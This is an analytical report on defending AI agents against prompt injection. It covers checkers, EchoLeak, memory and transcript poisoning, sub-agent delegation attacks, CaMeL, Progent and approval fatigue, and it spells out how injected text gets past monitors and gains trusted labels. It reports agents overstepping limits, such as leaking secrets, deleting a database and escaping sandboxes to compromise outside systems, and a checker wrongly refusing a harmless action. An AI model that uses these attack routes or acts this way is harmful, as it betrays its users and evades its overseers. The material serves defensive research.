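ChannelGuard blocked all 90 attacks on Llama, but Llama also resisted all 90 without it. With GPT-5, it mostly seems to have stopped attacks that Azure's filter would have caught. It prevented successful attacks only with Qwen, where there were only six to prevent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 100% detection rate from the Llama runs, even though the check made no difference to the outcome. Hossain and colleagues do point out that overlap has one benefit, since an application with its own check keeps that protection when its developer changes models or cloud providers.

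### Hiding the attacker's text from the checker

The last arrangement in the comparison of checkers keeps the shared text away from the checker, so it never reads the email that the attacker wrote to persuade the agent. Suppose the checker sees that the user asked for the latest message and that the agent is now trying to forward the whole inbox to an unknown address. It only has to notice that the action doesn't fit the request.

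Anthropic uses a version of this in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. According to an Anthropic engineering post, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool outputs or Claude's own messages. Removing Claude's messages matters because an agent misled by an attacker might repeat the attacker's claims in them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. A separate probe screens tool outputs for injections.

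According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier is mainly meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic spent several months testing whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval requests, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid participants.

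Hiding the text from the checker can also remove information it needs. Suppose the user writes "do what Anna asks in her email," and the agent makes a call that sends a contract to an outside address. The checker sees the instruction and the call but not the email, so it can't tell whether Anna asked for this or somebody else planted the request. It must either block legitimate work or trust the agent, which an attacker may have misled about what Anna wants. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. A vague request can therefore cause both the agent and the checker to fail, even though only the agent read the attacker's text.

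The arrangement also needs a trustworthy request to compare the action with. Sidot's pipeline had none, because the attacker had written the request that started the work. A checker comparing the code with that request would have found that they matched.

### What two deployed checkers receive

Li and colleagues examined the checkers in Claude Code and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A script played the agent, so the researchers could choose each action and record what reached the checker. Both checkers received the text of the proposed action, but Codex CLI's also received tool output and the agent's own justification. It can therefore judge whether an action fits what a file or web page contains, which Claude Code's checker can't do. However, it also reads the attacker's words and any argument the agent has picked up from them.

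Showing the checker only the agent's actions, without tool outputs, limits the attacker's influence on it but doesn't eliminate it. An injected instruction can still determine the wording of a command or the contents of a file that the agent writes, and the checker has to read these to judge them.

Li and colleagues first tested what happens when a checker breaks down by replacing its replies with five kinds of failure, including malformed answers, dropped connections and silence. Both products blocked the action in all five cases, though only after one to three minutes of retries. Crashing the checker in these ways therefore would not get an attacker's action through.

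They then tested one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as the checker in both products, using harmless actions. It approved 30 of 30 in Codex CLI and 14 of 15 in Claude Code. In the one refusal, it described an action on a harmless test file as irreversible destruction, and the message returned to the agent suggested trying another tool. Each check used about 6,000 input tokens in Codex CLI and between 30,000 and 180,000 in Claude Code, so checking every action with a second model can be expensive.

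The experiment did not include inputs designed to get a harmful action approved, so it did not measure either checker's miss rate or its correlation with the agent. A usable checker must approve nearly all harmless actions, but a checker that approved every action would have scored at least as well on the harmless ones.

Li and colleagues describe the checker as in the same trust domain as the agent it judges, meaning that whoever controls the agent can also influence the checker. In Codex CLI, the agent can affect more than the text the reviewer reads, because it can also write to the file that stores the reviewer's verdict. An attacker who took over the agent might therefore be able to change a verdict without influencing the reviewer.

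## What does an attacker gain when the model gives way?

An attacker who gets a hostile email past a spam filter has only put a message in the user's inbox. If the email assistant then obeys that message, the attacker can use whatever permissions the assistant has. The attacker may also be able to leave instructions for later sessions and influence whether the assistant asks the user before it acts.

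### The assistant's permissions

A sender who uses the assistant's permissions has gained authority that nobody granted them, which is called privilege escalation. How much they gain depends on the assistant's tools. If the assistant can only read and summarize mail, the attacker seems to get a misleading summary at most. If it can also forward mail, the attacker can get the inbox, and if it can pay invoices, the attacker can get money. The same style of email might work in all three cases.

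Coding agents usually have far more authority than an email assistant because they run with the ambient authority of the person who started them. Li and colleagues found that under Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, a process could read the environment variables of the user's other programs. These are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they can include secrets such as keys for online services, which few users mean to give a coding agent. When the researchers asked the agents to read such a secret, Codex CLI's agent revealed it every time, and Claude Code's did so in four of its five runs. Under Gemini CLI, the model always hid the secret in its output, but the harness did not require this.

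### EchoLeak

An assistant can leak data even without a tool for sending mail. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, answers questions by retrieving passages from an organization's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that a single email from an outsider could get Copilot to gather other data it had access to and put that data into a web request the outsider could observe, without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

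Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished its fix in May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both ratings are for an attack that requires no privileges and no action by the victim.

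TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' objection that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. Its permission checks did not prevent the attack, presumably because it had the right to read the data on its user's behalf.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes an attack that evaded Microsoft's separate classifier for detecting injections, as well as other protections. The classifier's mistake alone would only have let a hostile email into Copilot's input. The data got out because Copilot then followed the email's instructions and could send a request to the outside.

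Willison (2025) calls the combination behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have prevented the theft, even if Copilot had still followed the instructions in the email. The last is easy to overlook, because a product that cannot send mail may still be able to send data out by displaying links or fetching web pages.

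A similar attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the research agent on OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the published account includes no evidence of victims. OpenAI now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on the setting that gives its coding agent network access, partly because of prompt injection.

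### What narrower permissions prevent

Developers can limit the damage by giving an agent fewer permissions. Paul and Nandy tested this in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) with six agents that analyzed financial documents together. Rules outside the models gave each agent only the tools for its role, so the agent that retrieved documents could not run code. These rules stopped every observed attempt by an agent to use a tool outside its role.

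The rules did much less to stop the agents from following injected text. Injections in tool outputs succeeded 34% of the time with the rules, down from 43% without them, and injections in messages between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. Many of the remaining attacks probably misused authority the agents were supposed to have. For example, an agent that checks compliance needs no extra tool to approve something it should reject.

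The models in this test were old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3), and the attacks did not adapt to the defenses, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The limit on tools depends less on the model, since an agent cannot use a tool that the surrounding software withholds. If the email assistant can forward mail only to the user's accountant, a hostile email can at worst make it send the accountant something they should not have. The user also can't have the assistant forward mail to anyone else.

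### Instructions that return later

Suppose the assistant keeps notes on its user's preferences. An attacker sends an email that persuades it to record that copies of all invoices should go to an outside address. A week later, the harness loads the notes at the start of a new session, without the email. The entry now looks to the assistant like a standing preference of its user, and a filter on incoming mail has nothing to inspect.

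Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents would allow this. They replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls, which shows what the harness permits regardless of the model's behavior. In all three products, text that the script saved in a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user's general memory file loaded in every project. Deleting the file left a copy of the note's text in the session transcript.

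Saved notes can also carry a more trusted label when an agent reloads them. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, traced how six coding agents label the files they load. An ordinary file that an agent opens while working enters as tool output. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI automatically load instruction files at the level of a user message, and some other products load them at the level of a system message. If an agent copies a sentence from a web page into one of these files, that sentence can therefore move up the instruction hierarchy.

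Saved sessions have the same weakness. When a user resumes a session, the harness rebuilds the conversation from a transcript on disk. Li and colleagues added a forged record to the transcript, and each of the three products loaded it as a user message in eight of eight runs. The products ignored records in the wrong format in six of six runs, so they checked a record's format but not its source. The agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts in the mode that skips approval prompts.

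To forge a user's message, an attacker needs write access to the user's files, which an outsider would have to get by persuading the agent or breaking in some other way. The researchers' forged records contained harmless text, and they did not measure how often a model would obey a malicious record. The resumed sessions did not inherit the earlier permission mode, so a forged message would not automatically restore permissions the user had granted before.

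Ordinary intruders leave things behind too, which is why Palo Alto Networks offered its customers a special factory reset. An administrator can replace a firewall's software with a clean copy from the vendor, but no vendor has a clean copy of one user's preferences, and a planted note about invoices may look much like a genuine one. Starting every session without notes or old transcripts would remove this hiding place, but the user would have to repeat their preferences each time.

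### Sub-agents and borrowed labels

An agent can also start sub-agents, which are additional model runs that each handle part of a task. Ideally, each would get only the permissions it needs, but Li and colleagues found that a sub-agent could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could. This held in all 45 runs across the three products and their permission modes. If the email assistant worked this way, a sub-agent that only had to read one attachment would also have permission to forward the inbox.

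Delegation can also change the label on an attacker's text. In the coding agents that He and colleagues studied, the parent agent writes the task and the harness gives it to the sub-agent as a user message. If the parent copied the task from a stranger's file, the stranger's instruction appears to come from the user.

The researchers tested this with 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a login key, deleting a database or opening remote access to the computer. First they left malicious instructions in a project file, making ten attempts with each of three known injection styles. Then they used text in the project to get the parent agent to delegate the harmful step to a sub-agent. They allowed up to ten attempts per goal and stopped when one succeeded.

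| Coding agent (model) | Goals reached from the file alone | Goals reached through a sub-agent | Attempts through a sub-agent that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 32% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 62% |
| Qwen Code (Qwen3.7 Max) | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 62% |
| Kimi (Kimi 3) | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 65% |
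| OpenCode (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 73% |

These figures come from tests without any review of the agents' actions. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic review by a second model, but the attacks through a sub-agent still reached every goal with it switched on. In one case, Codex's reviewer rated the action as high risk but approved it because a false label in the record made it appear that the user had explicitly asked for it.

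The zeros in the table are good evidence for hierarchy training. Three of the six agents resisted every correctly labeled attack, although these attacks did not adapt to the models. The contrast with the attacks through a sub-agent does not show that the label alone made the difference. Those attacks used different wording, and a sub-agent that receives only a short task lacks the surrounding text that might have made its parent suspicious.

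Another experiment in the paper suggests that a high rank is not always enough to make a model follow an instruction. The researchers installed a custom sub-agent whose system message openly called for adding harmful code to a program. Claude Code's sub-agent added the code for none of the 13 goals, Codex's for 7 and OpenCode's for all 13. When the system message referred to a separate script and did not describe the harm, every product reached all 13 goals, so Claude Code's refusals depended on the harm being visible.

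Besides delegation, text can gain a more trusted label through storage. Some harnesses let an agent schedule a task or store a long-term goal, then send the stored text back to the model as a user message. He et al. tested four such routes, and the attack achieved all 13 goals through each one. Short sessions would help against instructions stored for later, but not against delegation, which takes place within a single session.

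The mislabeling occurs in ordinary software, so programmers can fix at least part of it. A harness could label a delegated task as coming from another agent rather than the user. Tracing the task's real source would be harder, because the parent agent writes the task in its own words after reading both the user's request and the stranger's file, and may draw on both. Treating every such task as untrusted would stop sub-agents from doing legitimate work.

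### Who decides whether to ask the user?

A spam filter quarantines messages by a fixed rule. A message's wording affects its score, but it can't change what the server does with messages that score too high.

Similarly, agents often use referral to a human, stopping to ask a person before taking an action. A hostile email can't override that decision through persuasion if the harness decides when to ask. But if the model decides, an attacker who has persuaded it to forward the inbox may also have persuaded it that no approval is needed.

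OpenHands, an open-source platform for building coding agents, can let the model make much of this decision. OpenHands' *Security* describes an extra field where the agent's own model rates the risk of each tool call that can change something. The model fills in the field while it writes the call, and no second model checks the rating. Under the default policy, the harness uses the rating as follows.

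| Model's rating | Examples in the documentation | Does the harness ask the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading files, searching | No |
| Medium | Editing files, calling an online service | No |
| High | Deleting files, running system commands | Yes |
| Unknown | Complex or ambiguous commands | Yes |

The rating determines whether anyone sees the action before it happens, though it does not block anything by itself. If an attacker persuades the model to rate a deletion as low risk, the user has no part in the decision. Even without that manipulation, the rating might not help the email assistant's user, because forwarding a message through an online service would fit the documentation's examples of medium risk.

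Developers can write their own guidelines for the ratings, and one sample policy treats sending any data outside as high risk. But the harness puts these guidelines in the agent's system message. The model still has to apply them after reading the attacker's text, which makes the rating another case of self-enforcement.

OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* acknowledges that the model "can be manipulated" and describes fixed rules that look for dangerous commands. A developer can combine these rules with the model's risk rating, and the harness uses whichever risk level is higher. A manipulated model can't lower a rating that a rule has set to high, but it can still understate the risk of anything the rules don't recognize. Developers can also have the harness ask for confirmation of every action, whatever its rating.

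Even when the harness asks the user to approve an action, the model may influence the decision. In OpenHands' example code, the approval prompt shows the model's summary of the action, if there is one, and then at most the first 100 characters of the action itself. An attacker who controlled the model could have it describe forwarding the inbox as backing up the user's mail, and the prompt might cut off before the recipient's address. This is only sample code, and a developer could take the address directly from the tool call and show it first.

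### How carefully people read approval requests

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, asking users to approve every command or file change leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

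According to an account on the website Hyrax, participants in a controlled study by Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Participants blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. If users did no better against injected commands, asking them for approval would stop about one attack in seven, and fewer late in a long session.

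Anthropic used the study to support making its classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. Paid participants may also have been less careful than people protecting their own files. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were presumably low at the beginning too.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script but not what the script will do. These counts do not show how often review works, because incident reports leave out cases where a user stopped an action in time.

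People may pay more attention when an agent asks them to make fewer but larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts. However, users may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they would spot an attack in a plan.

### Fixed rules and warnings from the model

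For the email assistant, a fixed rule could require the user's approval before mail goes to an address they have never written to. The harness would apply the rule regardless of how the model interpreted the email, and would show the user the real address and the number of messages. These approval prompts would be rare enough that the user might read them. An attacker would then have to deceive the user as well as the model, or find an action the rule does not cover.

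Rules like this need updating. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a user who approved an address for one invoice may not want the assistant to send contracts there. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which discusses how software developers make permission decisions, also notes that an agent may respond to a denied action by trying another way to reach the same result.

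A model that notices an attack can warn the user in a way that a junk folder can't. When He and colleagues left malicious instructions in a project file, some agents refused to run the harmful script or asked the user first, and agents based on Gemini sometimes removed the harmful code before continuing. Sub-agents given delegated tasks also occasionally inspected the script and asked for confirmation. But in one test, a Claude Code sub-agent ran a script that deleted a database before warning the user and asking whether they had intended it.

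## What can be enforced outside the model, and what remains?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes building the whole agent around rules that the harness applies, like the one requiring approval for new addresses. On this view, developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can propose any action, but ordinary software checks each proposal against a written policy that no email or web page can loosen. Security holds if the software stops a forbidden action, even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

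Enforcement outside the model works only if the software checks every route to a protected resource, which is one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. In one case from the paper, Claude Code asked users to approve many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but let a common network diagnostic command run without approval. An injected instruction could make Claude Code use that command to send out secret keys.

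### Willison's two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an early design of this kind. It splits the assistant into a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and has the tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them and carries out the privileged model's actions.

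Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

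If the email contains an instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can only produce text. The privileged model, which could forward mail, never receives any of the email or the summary. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

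Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats everything the user types as trustworthy, even though somebody could trick the user into pasting in an attacker's text.

A team at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. In its example, the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and the meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant makes the planned call but sends the document to the wrong person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026)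 reaches a similar result formally: an injection cannot add a tool call under this design, but it can get private notes copied into a reply the plan already included.

### CaMeL on the email assistant

The same DeepMind team designed CaMeL to close this gap (Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

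The privileged model receives only this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the last email | Mail tool | The email is untrusted |
| Find Bob's address in it | Quarantined model | The address comes from the email, so it is untrusted too |
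| Send the reminder to that address | Mail tool, if the policy allows it | The recipient is an untrusted value |

Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the policy to these records. In Willison's example, the policy always allows the assistant to fetch mail but lets it send mail only to trusted recipients. The interpreter sends the reminder if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise it can ask the user.

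An instruction in the email to forward the inbox has no effect, because the model that wrote the program never read the email and included no forwarding step. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can alter only the value of a variable, and the policies exist to check those values. The value can affect which branch of the program runs if the privileged model wrote a branch that depends on it, but it cannot add a branch.

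CaMeL's records, known as capabilities, are tags that show where a value came from and who may read it. They differ from the tokens Hardy proposed. In the leaked-notes case, the interpreter would tag as private both the notes and anything the quarantined model wrote after reading them, and the policy would block the reply.

CaMeL is close to the parameterized query that protects databases, since the structure of the task is complete before any untrusted text arrives. It separates instructions from data by never showing the data to the model that plans, rather than by teaching a model to tell them apart.

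### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite from the original paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, ran CaMeL on the same benchmark with other models and found a much higher cost.

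| Agent model | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 38.0% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29.8% | 26.5% | 32.3% | 0.0% |

Nobody was available to approve actions in these tests, so every action that needed approval failed. Hempel and colleagues also compared CaMeL with their own defense and ran each configuration once. The choice of model probably matters too, because the privileged model has to write a correct program without seeing the data it will process. The two studies' security results agree well, but the reduction in completed tasks could range from slight to severe, depending on the model and on who can approve actions.

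Open-ended tasks are harder still. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that require them to keep planning as they find new information, sometimes by following helpful instructions they come across. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model. No attacks succeeded either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing. CaMeL's program is written before the agent has read anything, so it can't include steps that the agent can only learn about by reading. *AutoDojo* also notes that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools.

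### Leaks that the policy does not cover

CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, where information can leak without passing through a value that the interpreter checks. One relied on errors that an attacker could trigger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who can see the details of blocked requests may also learn something about the private notes, whereas seeing only which tool the interpreter blocked is harmless.

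*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, adds that information flows that are each permissible may still do harm in combination. CaMeL also does not protect the content of text. If a hostile email makes the quarantined model write a misleading summary, the controller displays it, and the user may act on it.

The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. An attacker's text in the database stayed quarantined until the coordinator included it in a request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the text and added a step that emailed private data to an outsider. He et al. found the same kind of mislabeling when coding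 agents delegated work to sub-agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. So the gap is real, but ordinary attacks rarely exploited it. An attacker who knew about it could presumably succeed much more often.

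### Dropping privileges after reading

David C recommends a simpler rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Since nobody would give a stranger access to privileged tools, a model that reads email from strangers shouldn't have that access either.

The rule stops the email attack without having to detect it. A stranger can send the user a message but can't read the inbox or forward it. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, it has the same limits, so it can only tell the user what the email says. Biba's integrity model, a version of this rule from the 1970s, lowers a program's trust level when the program reads less trustworthy data, then forbids it to change anything above its new level. Narisetty and colleagues apply this model to agents.

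This rule makes the assistant much less useful. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent loses access to the calendar as soon as it reads the email. The user then has to add the meeting by hand, or the harness has to start a separate run that has the user's privileges but hasn't read the email.

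The loss grows as the agent reads more. Hempel and colleagues note that if an agent's later actions are all trusted as little as what it has read, it may be unable to add a summary of a web page to a local file, even if the user asked for that. An assistant that has read messages from ten people could safely keep only the privileges that all ten share. CaMeL avoids this loss because its privileged model never reads the messages, but that model therefore can't change its plan in response to them.

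Both designs also depend on knowing whose text the model is reading. Anna may have more privileges than a stranger, but a stranger may forge her address, or Anna may forward a stranger's message without reading it closely. The harness has to assign each piece of text to a source before it can apply any rule. Narisetty and colleagues found this step underspecified in every system they reviewed.

Other designs make a similar trade-off. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who acknowledge that their patterns gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

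### An attack on the model that writes the policy

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reviewed defenses outside the model and objected that researchers had mostly tested them against fixed attacks. Many trained models and detectors had looked strong in the same kind of test before Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty's group then ran an adaptive test on one system, Progent, which checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list of permissions.

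Progent's check is deterministic, so the same call and the same permissions always give the same result. But a language model writes the permissions, and it can widen them after reading what a tool returns. Narisetty and colleagues attacked this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorized. They used Qwen2.5-7B both to act as the agent and to write the permissions, and averaged results over three runs on part of AgentDojo.

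| | No defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The defense held, but the agent completed far fewer tasks, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

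The result is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. It was a single handwritten template, not refined by automated search. The office-work results can't show whether Progent helps, since the small model ignored those injections without any defense. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an attack that used only permitted actions, which they identify as the next test to run. The work has not been peer reviewed, and their company builds this type of security tool.

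A somewhat stronger test, AutoDojo, supports the same conclusion. In it, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, learning each time only whether the attack worked. Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defense and 7.7% with Progent. Progent still prevented most attacks after this limited adaptation, though a more determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

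### Leong's monitor

Leong tested two checks that involve no model. The first controls what enters an agent's memory. Every legitimate record carries a signature, a code computed from the record's contents and a secret key, and the software discards any record whose signature is missing or wrong. The second controls file deletion. Before the model runs, the software may issue a token that covers one folder. The model never sees the token, and when it tries to delete a file, the software checks whether the file is in that folder.

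Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 750 of them, the attacker's record had no signature, a signature made with the wrong key, altered contents, an expired date, or a reused single-use code. The software rejected all 750 records before any model read them.

In the other 600 trials, the models received text and could try to delete real files in a test environment. They made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the software blocked every one. In 34 of these, the model used a link that was inside the folder but pointed to files elsewhere. The software blocked them because it first found out where the link led. A simpler check that only compared the file path with the folder's name would have allowed all 34. A check outside the model can therefore be immune to persuasion and still be wrong, but a programmer can find and correct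 this kind of mistake.

Attacks usually succeeded, however, when the attacker asked for something the token allowed. In 42 trials, a validly signed record called for an unwanted deletion inside the permitted folder, and the agent carried it out in 31. The number rose to 36 when Leong let the models write longer outputs. With the longer output limit, the agents carried out 144 of 150 deletions that the owner had approved. The software treated the wanted and unwanted deletions the same way because both were within the folder and the token was valid.

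The signature didn't help either. Leong had assumed a legitimate program might collect an attacker's text and sign it, as a mail importer might sign every email it stores. A valid signature shows which program stored the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the writer had any right to ask for a deletion.

These were tests of whether the checks worked correctly, and Leong does not present them as a measure of resistance to adaptive attackers. A wrong signature fails every time by design, so 750 rejections are no stronger evidence than 75. Nobody tried to steal the key, forge a token or change a file between the check and the deletion. Of a separate set of 473 attacks, only 33 reached the software. They exposed one flaw, a record dated in the future that passed the test for freshness, and Leong corrected it. Three calls in the main test named a code-running tool that the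 software did not control. The test environment ignored them, but in a real product such a tool might offer a way around the check.

### Requests that leave the decision open

No improvement to the token check would have stopped those 31 deletions without also stopping legitimate ones. A narrower token would have helped if the user had known in advance which files to delete. But users often ask an agent to clean up a folder because they want it to decide what to delete.

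*AutoDojo* sorted AgentDyn's 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves unspecified, and found that only 18 fully specify the action. In 30, the agent has to find some detail, such as a recipient or an amount, and in 12 it has to find out what to do. Code can enforce a policy for these underspecified tasks, but somebody still has to work out what the policy should be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what the user meant. For instance, a rule against sharing sensitive data needs a definition of "sensitive" that fits the occasion. The paper treats translating ordinary language into reliable policies as an open research problem.

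KAIROS, a defense built by Hempel and colleagues, illustrates how much depends on these judgments. It is designed to run the agent in a virtual machine and check every file change and network request that leaves the machine. It releases an action immediately if the details that control it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source and the data is allowed to go to that destination. It can hold most other actions while the agent keeps working on a temporary copy of its files. A second model then approves or refuses each held action before it becomes irreversible.

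On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, the fixed policy approved 83% of actions on ordinary tasks without consulting the second model, which judged the rest. When Hempel and colleagues removed that model and refused every action the policy could not approve, the share of tasks completed fell by about half, from 85.1% to 42.7%. The attack success rate was 2.7% with the second model and about the same without it.

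The second model will probably do worse against attackers who study it than it did against these fixed attacks. In AutoDojo's adaptive test, 8.8% of attacks got through KAIROS. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated the attacker's instructions in that document as approved by the user. A request such as "do what Anna asks in her email" therefore exposes the second model to the attacker as well.

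KAIROS limits what a fooled judge can do. The judge, a second model, can release only the actions that the policy left undecided, and it can't override a refusal. Letting the user make those decisions instead would keep the attacker's text away from a model, but it would increase approval fatigue.

### How far to rely on training

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that resistant models reduce the burden on other defenses, but argues that security must not rest on them alone. A policy has advantages over training. People can read it, explain why it blocked an action and analyze what it permits. If they tighten it and enforcement works correctly, everything it used to forbid is still forbidden. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, because the new version may resist one attack better and another worse.

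Leong's results show how hard it is to rely on a model's behavior. GPT-5.2 obeyed a forged notice 0% of the time in one test in July 2026, 24% on August 14 and 9% two days later. The tests may have differed in other ways, so OpenAI did not necessarily change the model, but a developer who had seen only the July result would have trusted the model too much.

One objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever contains them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal evaluation, running with some safeguards off, used a shared service for downloading software to communicate between sandboxes and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The paper replies that the containment failed because it did not cover the shared service, so the incident doesn't show that containment is impossible. This is fair, but it implies that complete coverage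 is hard to achieve, so a model that doesn't look for gaps is worth having until developers achieve it.

The case for training is strongest where permissions can't block a harmful action. In Leong's 42 trials, the model's judgment was the only remaining protection, and it usually failed. The requests were for ordinary file deletions, though, and models might refuse more often when the harm is obvious. Training can also help a model detect when a permitted action doesn't fit the user's request, which a check on folders or addresses can't do.

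If the software correctly blocks deletions outside a folder, an attacker can't get past the block by trying repeatedly. But when the software permits an action, each new attempt is another chance to persuade the model to misuse it. A dangerous permission is therefore unsafe to grant even if training makes misuse rare.

How much a developer lets the model decide should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An email assistant that may write only to the user's accountant can reasonably decide which invoices to include, because the user can correct a wrong choice with a second email. Its developer should not let it decide, after reading a stranger's message, whether to send the entire inbox to an address the user has never seen.
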